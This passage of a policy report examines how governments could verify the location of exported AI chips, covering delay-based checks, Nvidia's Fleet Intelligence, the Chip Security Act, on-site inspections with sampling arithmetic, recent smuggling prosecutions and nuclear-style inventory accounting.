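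Nobody sells accelerators with such a processor yet. Scher and Thiergart think adding location checks would probably take less than a year once the processor exists. They also note that a strong version of the processor would make the checks unnecessary, because governments could trust the hardware to follow the rules wherever it was.

### What a reply leaves open

The check works only while the chip is switched on and reachable. A chip in a crate cannot respond, and neither can one in a laboratory that keeps its computers off the internet for security. A smuggler can also block the challenges with an ordinary firewall. The landmark receives no response in any of these cases, or when a chip is broken, so the check cannot distinguish between them. At the failure rate Fist and Grunewald estimated, about 5,000 chips in a fleet of 100,000 would stop responding within a year simply because they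 had broken.

Missing responses can still be a useful lead. If 900 of a buyer's 1,000 chips stop responding a month after delivery, ordinary breakdowns are unlikely to explain it. The buyer cannot use the remaining 100 to respond in place of the others, because each chip has a different key. But the timing system does not give anyone the duty to notice missing responses or the authority to ask about them, so both must be established separately.

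A quick reply from a chip, like a registry entry, does not show who is using the chip or for what. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

### Satellites, trackers and signed statements

| Method | What it can establish | If the chip is switched off | Main weakness |
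|---|---|---|---|
| Delay-based verification | The chip with a certain key is within a certain distance of a landmark | Does not work | Someone copies the key out of the chip |
| Satellite positioning | The position of a receiver, often to within metres | Works only if the receiver has its own power | Weak signal indoors, and easy to fake |
| Tracker in a shipment | The route the package took | Works until the battery runs out | Someone finds it or repacks the goods |
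| Operator attestation | What the operator is prepared to sign | Works | The operator lies or is mistaken |

Phones can find their location by satellite, but the signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to imitate, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. A receiver also reports only its own position. If someone detaches it from the server, the GPUs can go to Shenzhen while the receiver stays in Malaysia.

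Trackers in shipments are useful during the period that delay-based checks miss. Reuters, citing two people with direct knowledge of the practice, reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips that they considered at high risk of diversion to China. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) names Dell, Supermicro, Nvidia and AMD among the manufacturers whose shipments the authorities were tracking.

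Chips are often smuggled between a lawful import into a third country and a later export, while they are in boxes. A hidden tracker can show agents that a crate has left its declared warehouse while they still have time to act. The tracker has to be secret to work well, so it suits a criminal investigation better than routine checks on every buyer. Because it tracks only the crate, someone must still read the serial numbers to prove which chips were inside.

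An operator attestation is a company's signed statement that it still has all its chips where it declared them. (Engineers also use "attestation" for the cryptographic signature that proves a chip's identity, which is unrelated to the operator's honesty.) Such a statement is cheap and covers spare chips in a storeroom. It is somewhat credible from a large cloud company that could lose its supply of chips for lying, but has very little credibility from a new reseller.

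CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compared these options and several others. The team judged whether each option was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, a method Feldgoise explained to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). They found that only delay-based checks and physical inspections currently met all four criteria. Satellite positioning, video inspections, mail-in inspections, inventory software and locating a chip from the networks it connects to all fell short on security, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability.

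### Prototypes and Nvidia's own software

Researchers have tested delay-based checks on H100s. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) calls this a successful but rudimentary prototype. According to Transformer, the demonstration used landmarks running on Google Cloud Run, an ordinary commercial service, and the chips' built-in ability to prove their identity. This is good evidence that chips already on the market can support these checks. It is much weaker evidence that the system can withstand someone who stands to make millions by cheating it, because the chips' owner in the demonstration was cooperative.

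A working system needs a firmware update for the chips and a network of landmark servers near the main data-centre regions. Transformer reports that IAPS estimates the update would cost less than $1 million and the network would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Even the higher figure is about the price of four 72-GPU racks. Renting servers from existing cloud companies might be cheaper, but the regulator would then have to trust what those companies say about the servers' locations.

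Estimates of the time required vary more. IAPS thought the update could take as little as six months, while Scher and Thiergart allow two to four years for ping-based tracking. The difference may be partly because they have different levels of security in mind. The update achieves little if an owner can reinstall old firmware that ignores the landmarks. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the H100's protection against this is strong enough, and say new chips could be necessary.

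Nvidia announced its own monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorised locations. The tool is free and was at first optional. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require all "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use it. Neoclouds can use the tool to show BIS officials the identity and location of their chips.

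Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and a single leading AI developer may own that many. Nvidia has not announced when the requirement starts, which chips it includes or what happens to a company that refuses. Voltgrid News, citing Tech Times, reports that the tool's cryptographic proof of identity works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. If so, the proof does not work on the H100 or H200, although the prototype worked on H100s.

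Nvidia uses its own servers as landmarks and sells chips to the companies it is checking. CSET would instead have an independent organisation, certified by BIS, operate the landmarks and the servers that collect the results. A single body would also track where every chip is meant to be, even after several resales, since each seller knows only its own customer.

### The Chip Security Act

Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Sponsors of the House version included Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat. The bill originally gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) extended this to a year. It also required chips to be "secured by" security mechanisms rather than "outfitted with" them, which makes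 it easier to accept methods that do not involve the chip itself.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. The Washington Examiner editorial *Pass the Chip Security Act* urged the rest of Congress to follow. Supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered on 28 June, shows in detail what the law could require.

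It permits periodic on-site audits and delay-based checks through a trusted landmark. It also permits an American company, or another company the Commerce Secretary considers reliable, to attest periodically that all its chips are accounted for. An American company that uses this option must also certify that it keeps secure control of the chips through operation, repair and disposal. Any other method is allowed if it gives "significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination. The Secretary may set different requirements for different regions and companies.

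The deadlines below assume, for illustration, that the law takes effect on 31 December 2026.

| Time after enactment | Date in this example | What the Commerce Department must do |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 31 December 2026 | Begin assessing possible mechanisms and their costs |
| 210 days | 29 July 2027 | Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | 27 September 2027 | Publish proposed regulations |
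| One year | 31 December 2027 | Issue the final rule and require a mechanism on exported chips |
| Two years | 31 December 2028 | Report on stronger mechanisms, then again each year for three years |

If the department found stronger mechanisms appropriate, it would have two more years to require them. In this example, the requirement could come as late as the end of 2030.

The final rule "may include" a duty to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is not in a forbidden country. Companies would first get a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. This clause is probably the most important one for delay-based checks, because without it a smuggler's simplest way to evade a check is to leave it unanswered. The text also allows, but does not require, the department to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, which would in effect be a registry.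 The department could demand the necessary information from anyone who designs, makes, sells or distributes the chips.

The amendment leaves large gaps. It does not cover chips in the United States, and it would cover chips already abroad only if someone exported or transferred them again. It does not direct the department to require physical changes to hardware, or features such as a kill switch that could disable a chip. The Secretary could waive the requirements after giving Congress 30 days' notice, if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and other conditions were met.

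The central duty also weakened between March and June. The committee's version required reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". Huizenga's text requires it to the extent consistent with the department's own recommendations, so the department would largely decide how strict its obligation is.

On 15 July, Senator Banks's office carried a report, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), which cited unnamed sources as saying that the Senate's package of agreed changes to the defence bill would include the Chip Security Act. On 18 November, Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal background, wrote in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that negotiations continued and that the final text should appear in December. Rehman also criticises the act's deadlines as far too long for such a fast-moving field. Lawmakers were still weighing the act at the end of November, according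 to Voltgrid News.

### Can it be done, and is it safe?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, recalls that Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this" during technical discussions. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from an interview he gave MIT Technology Review.

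Foster's account should not count for much on its own, because he is a cosponsor of the bill, Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. But Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reports that independent experts had already agreed with him that the technology was readily available. The H100 prototype also supports this view. Less than three weeks after the interview, Nvidia made its own location tool compulsory for many foreign customers, which makes it hard to argue that such a system cannot be built.

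The complaint that location checks are untested is fairer, at least about their performance against a determined opponent. CSET argues that delay-based checks have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. The greatest technical danger is that a smuggler extracts the chips' keys, sends the chips to China and loads the keys into a cheap device in Malaysia, which would answer every challenge on time.

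How much this matters depends on how difficult it is to extract a key. If each chip takes weeks of expert laboratory work, few smugglers will bother for a product worth $30,000. A software flaw that exposed the keys of thousands of chips at once would be far more serious. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to reveal tampering, since no device can be made completely tamper-proof. Inspectors therefore need to examine the chips in person occasionally, because landmarks cannot detect physical signs of tampering such as a broken seal.

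Another worry is that the mechanism would make honest owners less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* contends that mandatory location features could compromise the systems the chips power. The concern is reasonable because attackers look for mistakes in new firmware.

Several design choices reduce the risk. The landmark needs only a signature and a time, so it never has to see the customer's data. The server can open the connection itself and refuse all incoming ones. Huizenga's text directs the department to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity when it develops stronger mechanisms, and does not direct it to require anything that would meaningfully undermine a chip's security. These measures do not help sites that cannot go online, where the act's other options, such as attestations and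 audits, are a better fit.

The Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups warned Congress in July 2025 that the requirements could "come at too great a cost" without achieving their aims. They and Nvidia also fear that foreign customers will lose trust in American chips. The IAPS figures suggest that the equipment is affordable, but they leave out the cost of the staff who would have to investigate thousands of chips that don't respond.

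CSET calls the overall cost feasible but "non-trivial". Its researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks, though this result depends on the model's assumptions about how smugglers would respond. CSET still wants inspections to follow up leads from the delay-based checks. It would at first let companies use any method that meets its four criteria, and BIS would later decide whether to prescribe one.

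Foster wants to go further and plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require an advanced GPU to have a valid licence before it could connect. This would deal with smugglers who ignore the landmarks, because a chip that did not prove its status would be of little use. But a faulty licence check could also stop a lawful owner's work, a risk that the Chip Security Act avoids by only reporting where chips are.

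## Inspecting sites and counting chips

A chip that is switched off or in storage cannot respond to a landmark server, so someone eventually has to check it in person. BIS calls such a visit an end-use check. An official goes to the buyer's premises to confirm that exported goods are located and used as the buyer declared. Scher and Thiergart note that governments could begin inspecting data centres immediately, without waiting for more secure chips. However, inspectors need permission to enter the sites.

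### An inspection from start to finish

BIS works through five steps: targeting, scheduling, inspection, documentation and reporting. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) describes them in detail. An analyst first searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky buyers and destinations. With AI chips, obvious candidates include a new company that places a very large order and a buyer whose chips have stopped responding to a landmark. Picking some sites at random also makes sense, because smugglers can learn what attracts attention and avoid it.

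The analyst then notifies the foreign government, the company or both. An export control officer, a BIS official stationed abroad, arranges the visit with the US embassy and the host government.

Meanwhile, the analyst asks the exporter for the licence, export declaration, shipping papers and invoice, which give the inspector a list that the buyer did not write. The operator supplies its own inventory, with the rack position of each server. The inspector should compare the two before entering the building. If the exporter shipped 1,000 chips and the operator lists only 900, the comparison shows that 100 are unaccounted for, which counting the listed chips would not reveal.

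In the data hall, the inspector checks serial numbers against the list. Labels are weak evidence, and the operator controls the software that reads the serial numbers stored in the GPUs. The best evidence is a signed reply to a challenge, as in the remote checks, but with the challenge sent from the inspector's own computer. The inspector should disconnect the server from outside networks during this test, because otherwise a chip in another country could send the reply.

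The inspector also needs to check that the hardware works. They can run a demanding calculation on a few servers and watch the power meter, which should show about 10 kilowatts for eight H100s. The calculation's running time shows whether the chips are as fast as the declared model, so an older GPU with a new label would fail. A few minutes between customers' jobs is enough, which limits the disruption.

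Finally, the inspector can put a numbered seal across the server's lid or the rack door, so that the next inspector can check the seal instead of repeating the whole test. Technicians break a seal each time they replace a GPU, so the operator must log every broken seal, and the inspector must compare the log with the repair records. Scher and Thiergart would also install security cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips stay on site. BIS's five steps include neither seals nor cameras, so its checks establish only what was there on the day of the inspection.

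The officer writes a trip report and recommends one of three ratings. "Favorable" means the buyer is complying with the licence and the rules, and "unfavorable" means there are signs of a breach. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, for example because the buyer refused to cooperate or nobody could find the company.

### How many chips to check

Checking every chip in a large data centre would take weeks, but a random sample can reveal a large gap quickly. Suppose the list contains *N* chips, *d* of them are missing, and the inspector wants a probability *p* of finding at least one gap. The number of chips to check is approximately

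n ≈ (1 − (1 − p)^(1/d)) × (N − (d − 1)/2)

The formula comes from the chance that a sample of *n* out of *N* chips includes none of the *d* missing ones. The chance that it leaves out one particular missing chip is 1 − n/N. Given that, the chance that it also leaves out a second is 1 − n/(N − 1), and so on for all *d*. Multiplying these chances, with each denominator replaced by the average denominator, N − (d − 1)/2, gives a total chance of about (1 − n/(N − (d − 1)/2))^d. Setting this equal to 1 − p and solving for *n* produces the formula.

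For a list of 10,000 chips, the results are as follows.

| Chips missing | Checks for a 95% chance of finding a gap | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | about 59 | about 90 |
| 50 | about 580 | about 880 |
| 16 | about 1,700 | about 2,500 |
| 1 | 9,500 | 9,900 |

The number of checks needed depends mostly on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the site. If 5,000 chips were missing from a list of 100,000, about 59 checks would still be enough. At five minutes a chip, one inspector could do 59 checks in an afternoon and evening, but 580 would take six working days. Sampling therefore suits export controls, where the main worry is a buyer who has sold a large part of an order. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty is concerned with groups of chips only slightly larger than 16 H100s. Finding a gap that small takes so many checks that continuous monitoring looks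 more practical, and their plan initially gives inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips.

The formula assumes that the inspector chooses chips at random. If the operator suggests a convenient aisle, the inspector learns only about that aisle. Sampling whole servers is a less obvious mistake, because smugglers tend to take complete servers. If 5% of the servers are missing, a random choice of eight has only about a one in three chance of including a missing one, even though eight servers contain 64 GPUs. The inspector should draw 59 serial numbers at random from the full list and go to each chip, even if that means visiting 59 different servers.

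Sampling from the operator's list of chips also assumes that the operator compiled it honestly. An operator who deletes the missing chips from the list will pass any check based on a sample of it, which is why the exporter's papers are important. To find chips that should not be there, the inspector has to pick machines in the hall and look them up on the list.

The inspector also needs a test that can detect replicas. If the test detects only half of them, the inspector needs about 119 checks instead of 59, and if it detects none, no number of checks is enough.

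After 59 successful checks, an inspector can be fairly confident that fewer than 500 of the 10,000 chips are missing. But if 50 were missing, an inspector checking 59 chips would discover that any were missing only about a quarter of the time.

### Could the site hold them at all?

An official can catch some false declarations with simple arithmetic before visiting the site. Ten thousand H100s in eight-GPU servers need about 12.5 megawatts, plus power for cooling, so a site with a 3-megawatt connection cannot run them all at once. The floor plan should have room for 1,250 servers, and the cooling plant must be able to remove nearly as much heat as the servers draw in electricity. Contracts with the landlord and the power company are useful evidence because those businesses hold their own copies.

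The power check is better at ruling out a declaration than confirming one. A building with 15 megawatts of power could be full of ordinary web servers. Too little power can have an innocent explanation, since buyers sometimes receive hardware before the data centre is ready. In that case the chips should be in storage, where someone can count them.

Internet bandwidth is a weaker clue. A site that serves many cloud customers needs a fast outside connection, but a company can train a model with a modest one if all the chips are in the same building. The network inside the building is a better sign of training, because chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data and need many fast switches and cables to carry it.

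Satellite images can show when a building went up, how large its electrical substation is and how many cooling units are on the roof. They are good evidence against an operator's claim that a half-built site is in full use. Thermal images can indicate whether a large plant is giving off heat, but the detail is often poor. Each pixel from the thermal sensors on the US Landsat satellites is about 100 metres across, so a whole data centre can fit inside one, though some commercial sensors are sharper.

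These images cannot identify the processors inside a building or pick out a few racks rented in a shared one. Developers can also increasingly spread one training run across several smaller sites, and Scher and Thiergart expect hidden data centres to be difficult to detect. They would therefore put most of the effort into tracking chips from the factory, and search for suspicious buildings as a supplement.

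### The 130 servers in Taiwan

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people over the purchase of 130 Supermicro servers containing Nvidia's Blackwell B300 chips. They accuse eight of forgery and breach of trust related to illegal exports to China, and the ninth of helping to siphon funds from a distributor (Taipei Times, 2026). The account below is the prosecutors' allegation.

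Nvidia and Supermicro sell these servers only to approved buyers, who must document the end user and may not resell. For orders of more than eight servers, staff from both companies must also inspect the site, according to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026). Flying Tiger, a trading company, got onto the approved list and declared that it would install the servers in rented space in Taiwan. Chief Telecom's data centre, where the space was located, did not have enough electricity or bandwidth for them.

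The inspection took place anyway. TNW's *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China* (2026) reports that an Nvidia manager and a Supermicro employee took "unsuspecting" colleagues to the data centre and concealed that Flying Tiger had never leased enough space. The Nvidia manager then reported the inspection as complete, and Supermicro approved the sale.

A plausibility check should have stopped the sale. If each server held the usual eight GPUs and drew about 14 kilowatts, the order needed roughly 1.8 megawatts before cooling. The lease and the power contract would have shown that the site had too little power. But one of the defendants was a project manager at Chief Telecom, so an inspector would have needed the figures from someone further removed from the sale, such as the landlord's head office or the electricity company. The purchase also went through a distributor, Albatron,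 which helped keep Supermicro from examining the end user, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*.

ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that 74 servers reached China, 50 of them through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and then Hong Kong. Another 56 were about to leave for a company in Japan when Taiwanese customs officers noticed irregularities and stopped them.

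Unlike the companies, the customs officers had no stake in the sale and could intervene when the servers were leaving. The companies' visit was meant to assess a site before delivery, so even an honest inspection could not have shown where the servers went afterwards. The order arrived in three batches of 2, 64 and 64 servers. A seller can use such a schedule as a safeguard by counting the servers from each batch in their racks before releasing the next.

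Nvidia has since removed more than half of its Asian customers from the approved list, according to TNW. A shorter list is easier to supervise, but it would not prevent an employee from falsely reporting a completed inspection. Rotating inspectors and having someone outside the sales team sign off on each inspection would address that problem more directly.

### Replicas in a warehouse

The US indictment of March 2026 concerns a much larger scheme, in which the defendants allegedly prepared for inspections. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* names Yih-Shyan Liaw, Supermicro's co-founder; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in the company's Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. All three are presumed innocent unless convicted.

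Prosecutors allege that the men directed a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers from the manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. The company allegedly posed as the end user and had servers repackaged and sent on to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

The real servers were already gone when the manufacturer audited the buyer in August 2025, and the defendants had allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas in their place. They later relabelled some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection. The Justice Department describes this as an attempt to pass the inspection but does not say whether it succeeded.

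An inspector who counted boxes and read labels could have found every server on the list without detecting the replicas. If half of the servers in a warehouse are replicas, switching on five chosen at random has a 97% chance of exposing at least one. Warehouses rarely have enough power for this, but an inspector could take the five servers to a nearby data centre. The storage was also suspicious, because AI servers lose value quickly and an honest buyer has little reason to leave thousands of them in boxes.

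Surveillance cameras recorded the relabelling. This somewhat supports Scher and Thiergart's proposal to install cameras, provided that inspectors can see the footage and the owner cannot edit it.

### With or without warning

Advance notice helps smugglers, as the replicas illustrate. Rehman argues that inspections must be random or at very short notice, since companies could otherwise move incriminating objects before the inspectors arrive, and therefore objects that the Chip Security Act's audit option specifies only "periodic" visits. International nuclear inspectors use both scheduled and surprise visits. The Additional Protocol, an agreement many countries have signed with the International Atomic Energy Agency, generally lets them demand access to a site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection.

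BIS has no comparable treaty, and officers who arrived without the host government's consent could lose access to the country altogether. Notice is also useful for practical reasons, since a laboratory may be in the middle of a long training run, or the person who can open the server cages may be away. An officer who travels to another country and can't get in loses a good part of a week.

An honest operator needs time to find documents and arrange an escort, but it does not need to know which chips the inspector will check. A sensible compromise is to announce the visit but draw the serial numbers on arrival. At a site with 10,000 chips, the operator would then need to have all of them ready, since any could be in the sample. Inspectors can detect replicas by testing whether the sampled chips work. To prevent an operator from borrowing real chips from another of its sites, inspectors can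 visit both sites on the same day or seal the servers at the first one.

This makes announced visits good enough for most routine checks. Short-notice visits are worth the extra trouble when there is a specific lead, because an operator would need days to install hundreds of borrowed servers. BIS could make accepting them a condition of the export licence, although the host government would still have to agree. Scher and colleagues include "challenge inspections" in their proposed treaty, which would help with suspected undeclared sites.

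### What BIS can manage

BIS recorded 2,988 end-use checks in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. It told the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General that it had 11 export control officers and one analyst in ten locations abroad during that period. Two special agents based in the United States travelled to countries outside the officers' areas. A draft amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) states that BIS made more than 1,400 checks in 60 countries in fiscal year 2024. The amendment also states that BIS still had only 11 officers in 2025, and that dozens of countries had none assigned to them.

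That is about 130 visits per officer a year, covering every kind of controlled product, from machine tools to electronics. Fist and Grunewald proposed an inspection programme for AI chips alone, with capacity for about 20 times as many visits.

In June 2025 BIS wanted to increase its officers abroad from 12 to 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Its budget request for fiscal year 2027 would raise the number from 25 to more than 65, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. Some of the 25 posts may still be unfilled, since Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove spoke of "only 11" officers at a hearing with David Peters, the bureau's enforcement chief, according to Lokmat Times. The same request would increase the bureau's total budget from $235 million to $450 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*.

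At the current pace, 65 officers could make more than 8,000 visits a year. The usefulness of those visits will depend on the analysts who choose them. The inspector general's audit covered checks related to Russia and Belarus, but several of its findings would matter just as much for chips. Analysts searched millions of shipping records by hand, and one looked back 12 months while another went back as far as five years. Most did not say that they used the official targeting guidelines. Supporting documents were missing from the central system for 111 of the 157 checks the auditors examined, and for seven the analysts could not find even the trip report.

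Of the 676 checks in that group, BIS rated 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. Officers therefore failed to reach an answer more than twice as often as they found signs of a breach. BIS cites the combined share of unfavorable and unverified checks, almost 20%, as evidence that its checks are effective. That share suggests that analysts often chose well, but without a random group for comparison, nobody can say how much better they did than chance.

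The follow-up was also unreliable. One company did not respond to a request for a check and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the goods had supposedly gone. The officer recommended adding it to the Unverified List, a public list of buyers whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm, but the analyst never nominated it. BIS supervisors blamed staff turnover. More officers abroad will not solve such problems unless BIS also hires people to act on their reports, and the 2027 request includes 57 analysts.

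The auditors recommended that BIS estimate how many high-risk shipments it needs to check. BIS refused, arguing that the number depends on changing priorities and on whether officers can get access, and that a target would encourage rushed inspections. The concern about rushing is fair, because ten quick looks at labels are worth less than one working test. But BIS could also set a quality standard for each check. Without some estimate, Congress can hardly judge whether 65 officers are enough.

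More funding cannot get inspectors into countries that do not want them. When lawmakers asked Peters whether China was delaying end-use checks, he said he had "not yet seen evidence" of long delays, but agreed that waiting a year would not be reasonable. The issue became more pressing in July 2026, when officials first confirmed at a House hearing that Nvidia's H200 chips had begun shipping to China, according to Legis1. BIS now has to check licensed chips in a country whose government can decide whether and when BIS officers see them.

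## From a difference in the count to an explanation

A full count of a large data centre will seldom match the records exactly. The gap is the inventory difference, the number of chips the records say should be present minus the number counted. Nuclear regulators have long worked with the same quantity. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 74—Material Control and Accounting of Special Nuclear Material*, which sets US accounting rules for uranium and plutonium, defines it as

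ID = BI + A − R − EI

where BI is the inventory at the beginning of the period, A is what the site added, R is what it removed, and EI is the inventory at the end, which someone has to establish physically.

Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia starts 2027 with 12,000 accelerators at one site. It receives 8,000 more during the year and records 600 as sold, returned or scrapped, so its books show 19,400 at the end of December. Its staff then count 18,900 while an inspector watches:

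12,000 + 8,000 − 600 − 18,900 = 500

So 500 chips are missing, about 2.6% of the total. If they are H100s, they cost the company between $12.5 million and $20 million. The company is hypothetical, which keeps the arithmetic simple. A real case such as Megaspeed's is more complicated.

Any of the four numbers could be wrong. The opening stock normally comes from the previous count, so a mistake made then carries over. The receipts depend on delivery notes, and the removals often depend only on what the operator says. The count can be wrong if somebody skips a row of racks. The count also has to cover every chip, because a random sample can show that chips are missing but gives only a rough idea of how many.

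### Could bad records produce the gap?

If 0.5% of the 19,400 records were wrong, there would be 97 errors. If each error were independent and equally likely to add or remove one chip, most of them would cancel out. The standard deviation of the net error would be the square root of the number of errors, or about 10 chips. The total would therefore be off by less than 10 chips about two-thirds of the time, and almost never by more than 30.

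Technicians often make one entry for a whole server or rack, however, and then each mistake affects more chips. With *N* chips, *k* chips per entry and an error rate *e*, there are *N/k* entries, of which *eN/k* are wrong, and each wrong entry shifts the total by *k*. The standard deviation is therefore

σ = k × √(eN/k) = √(eNk)

| One entry covers | Entries | Expected errors | Standard deviation | Three standard deviations |
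|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | 19,400 | 97 | 10 chips | 30 chips |
| A server with eight GPUs | 2,425 | 12 | 28 chips | 84 chips |
| A rack of 72 GPUs | about 270 | 1 or 2 | 84 chips | 251 chips |

A gap of 500 is far outside all of these ranges. Even at a site made up of 72-GPU racks, staff would have to get about seven entries wrong, all in the same direction, to produce it, when one or two would be normal.

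This rules out random errors but not a single large one. If a clerk entered the same delivery of 63 servers twice, the books would show 504 chips too many. The size of the gap is a small clue. Whole servers cannot account for all of it because 500 is not a multiple of eight, so the investigator should expect to find more than one cause.

The result also depends on the assumed error rate. If 5% of the entries were wrong and each entry covered a rack, the standard deviation would be about 264 chips, and a gap of 500 would not be unusual. A regulator who judged each operator by its own error rate would therefore tolerate the largest gaps from the operators with the sloppiest records. It would be better to set one record-keeping standard for everyone and treat failing to meet it as a problem in itself.

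US nuclear rules combine a statistical test with a minimum quantity. *10 C.F.R. Subpart E—Formula Quantities of Strategic Special Nuclear Material* requires certain research operations to investigate a difference of more than 200 grams of plutonium if it also exceeds three times its estimated standard error. Another provision of the Code of Federal Regulations applies a stricter test to deliveries, requiring operators to compare what was shipped with what they received and investigate a difference above the same weight if it exceeds two standard deviations. A chip regulator could copy both rules, with a number of chips in place of the weight. The stricter test for deliveries would particularly suit chips, since smugglers often act while the goods are in transit.

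Regulators can easily borrow deadlines from nuclear rules too. For some nuclear plants, the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires a count at least every nine months. Within 60 days of starting the count, the operator has to calculate the difference and its standard error, correct the books and investigate. A data centre operator should be able to meet these deadlines comfortably, because software can read most of the serial numbers in an afternoon.

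Someone who steals a few chips at a time can stay below any fixed threshold. Suppose 60 chips disappear from the site every quarter and entries cover eight-GPU servers. Each quarter's gap is about two standard deviations, too small to trigger an investigation if the threshold is three. After a year, the total gap is 240 chips. Because random errors partly cancel over time, the standard deviation for four quarters is only twice as large, about 56 chips, and the total gap is more than four times that. This is why nuclear regulators also add up the differences over several periods and look for a trend.

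### Where the nuclear comparison holds

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls the inventory difference "material unaccounted for". Its safeguards glossary distinguishes between bulk material, such as powders and liquids, and separate items, such as fuel assemblies. Some difference is normal with bulk material, because nobody can weigh and analyse it perfectly and some of it sticks to the pipes. The agency's standard for a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel is a measurement uncertainty of 1%. If such a plant handled 1,000 kg of plutonium between counts, one standard deviation would be 10 kg.

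That is more than a "significant quantity", the approximate amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium it is 8 kg. A plant with good instruments and honest staff could therefore have that much plutonium unaccounted for and still be within the normal range.

Chips are items, so they do not have this problem. For items, the IAEA expects the difference to be zero and wants any other result investigated, although the cause may be only an accounting mistake. US rules for the most sensitive nuclear material go further and treat a single item in the wrong place as an alarm.

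With a good registry, an investigator can compare the two lists by serial number and find out which chips are missing. This is much more useful than the total, because a gap of 500 could mean that 500 chips are missing, or that 700 are missing and 200 unrecorded ones are present. Chips may have been swapped even if the difference is zero. The statistical thresholds are still useful where the records give only totals, and for deciding which of several hundred sites to look at first.

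The idea of a significant quantity is harder to apply to chips. The mass of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics, which does not change, while the number of chips needed to train a given model falls as chips and training methods improve. Time also matters, because 500 chips can do as much computation in two years as 1,000 can in one. A company that rents its chips to a customer the law excludes still has an inventory difference of zero.

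Methods of concealment are similar in both fields. The glossary lists dummy items, material borrowed from another site for an inspection, and false records that overstate what has left. False records would be the easiest method at the Malaysian site. If the company had recorded 1,100 removals instead of 600, there would have been no gap to investigate. Removals therefore need the same scrutiny as the difference, especially chips that the operator says it scrapped. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction. Owners would then have a financial reason to hand over the chips, and an official record would replace the operator's word.

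### How many missing chips matter?

Even one diverted chip can violate an export licence. But officials cannot investigate every missing chip equally thoroughly, so they need to judge how much computing power is missing. A convenient reference point is 12,000,000 TPP, the threshold at which the November 2026 rule on rentals applies. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes this much computing power as significant because companies can use it to train or run advanced models.

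If the 500 missing chips are H100s, their combined TPP is about 7.9 million, two-thirds of the 12,000,000 threshold. If they are B200s, it is about 18 million, one and a half times the threshold. A count of chips alone would not show this difference. Officials should also add up the gaps at all of an owner's sites, because three sites that each lost 300 H100s would exceed the threshold only when combined. A loss below the threshold can still be harmful, since the rule governs rentals and was not designed to set an acceptable number of missing chips.

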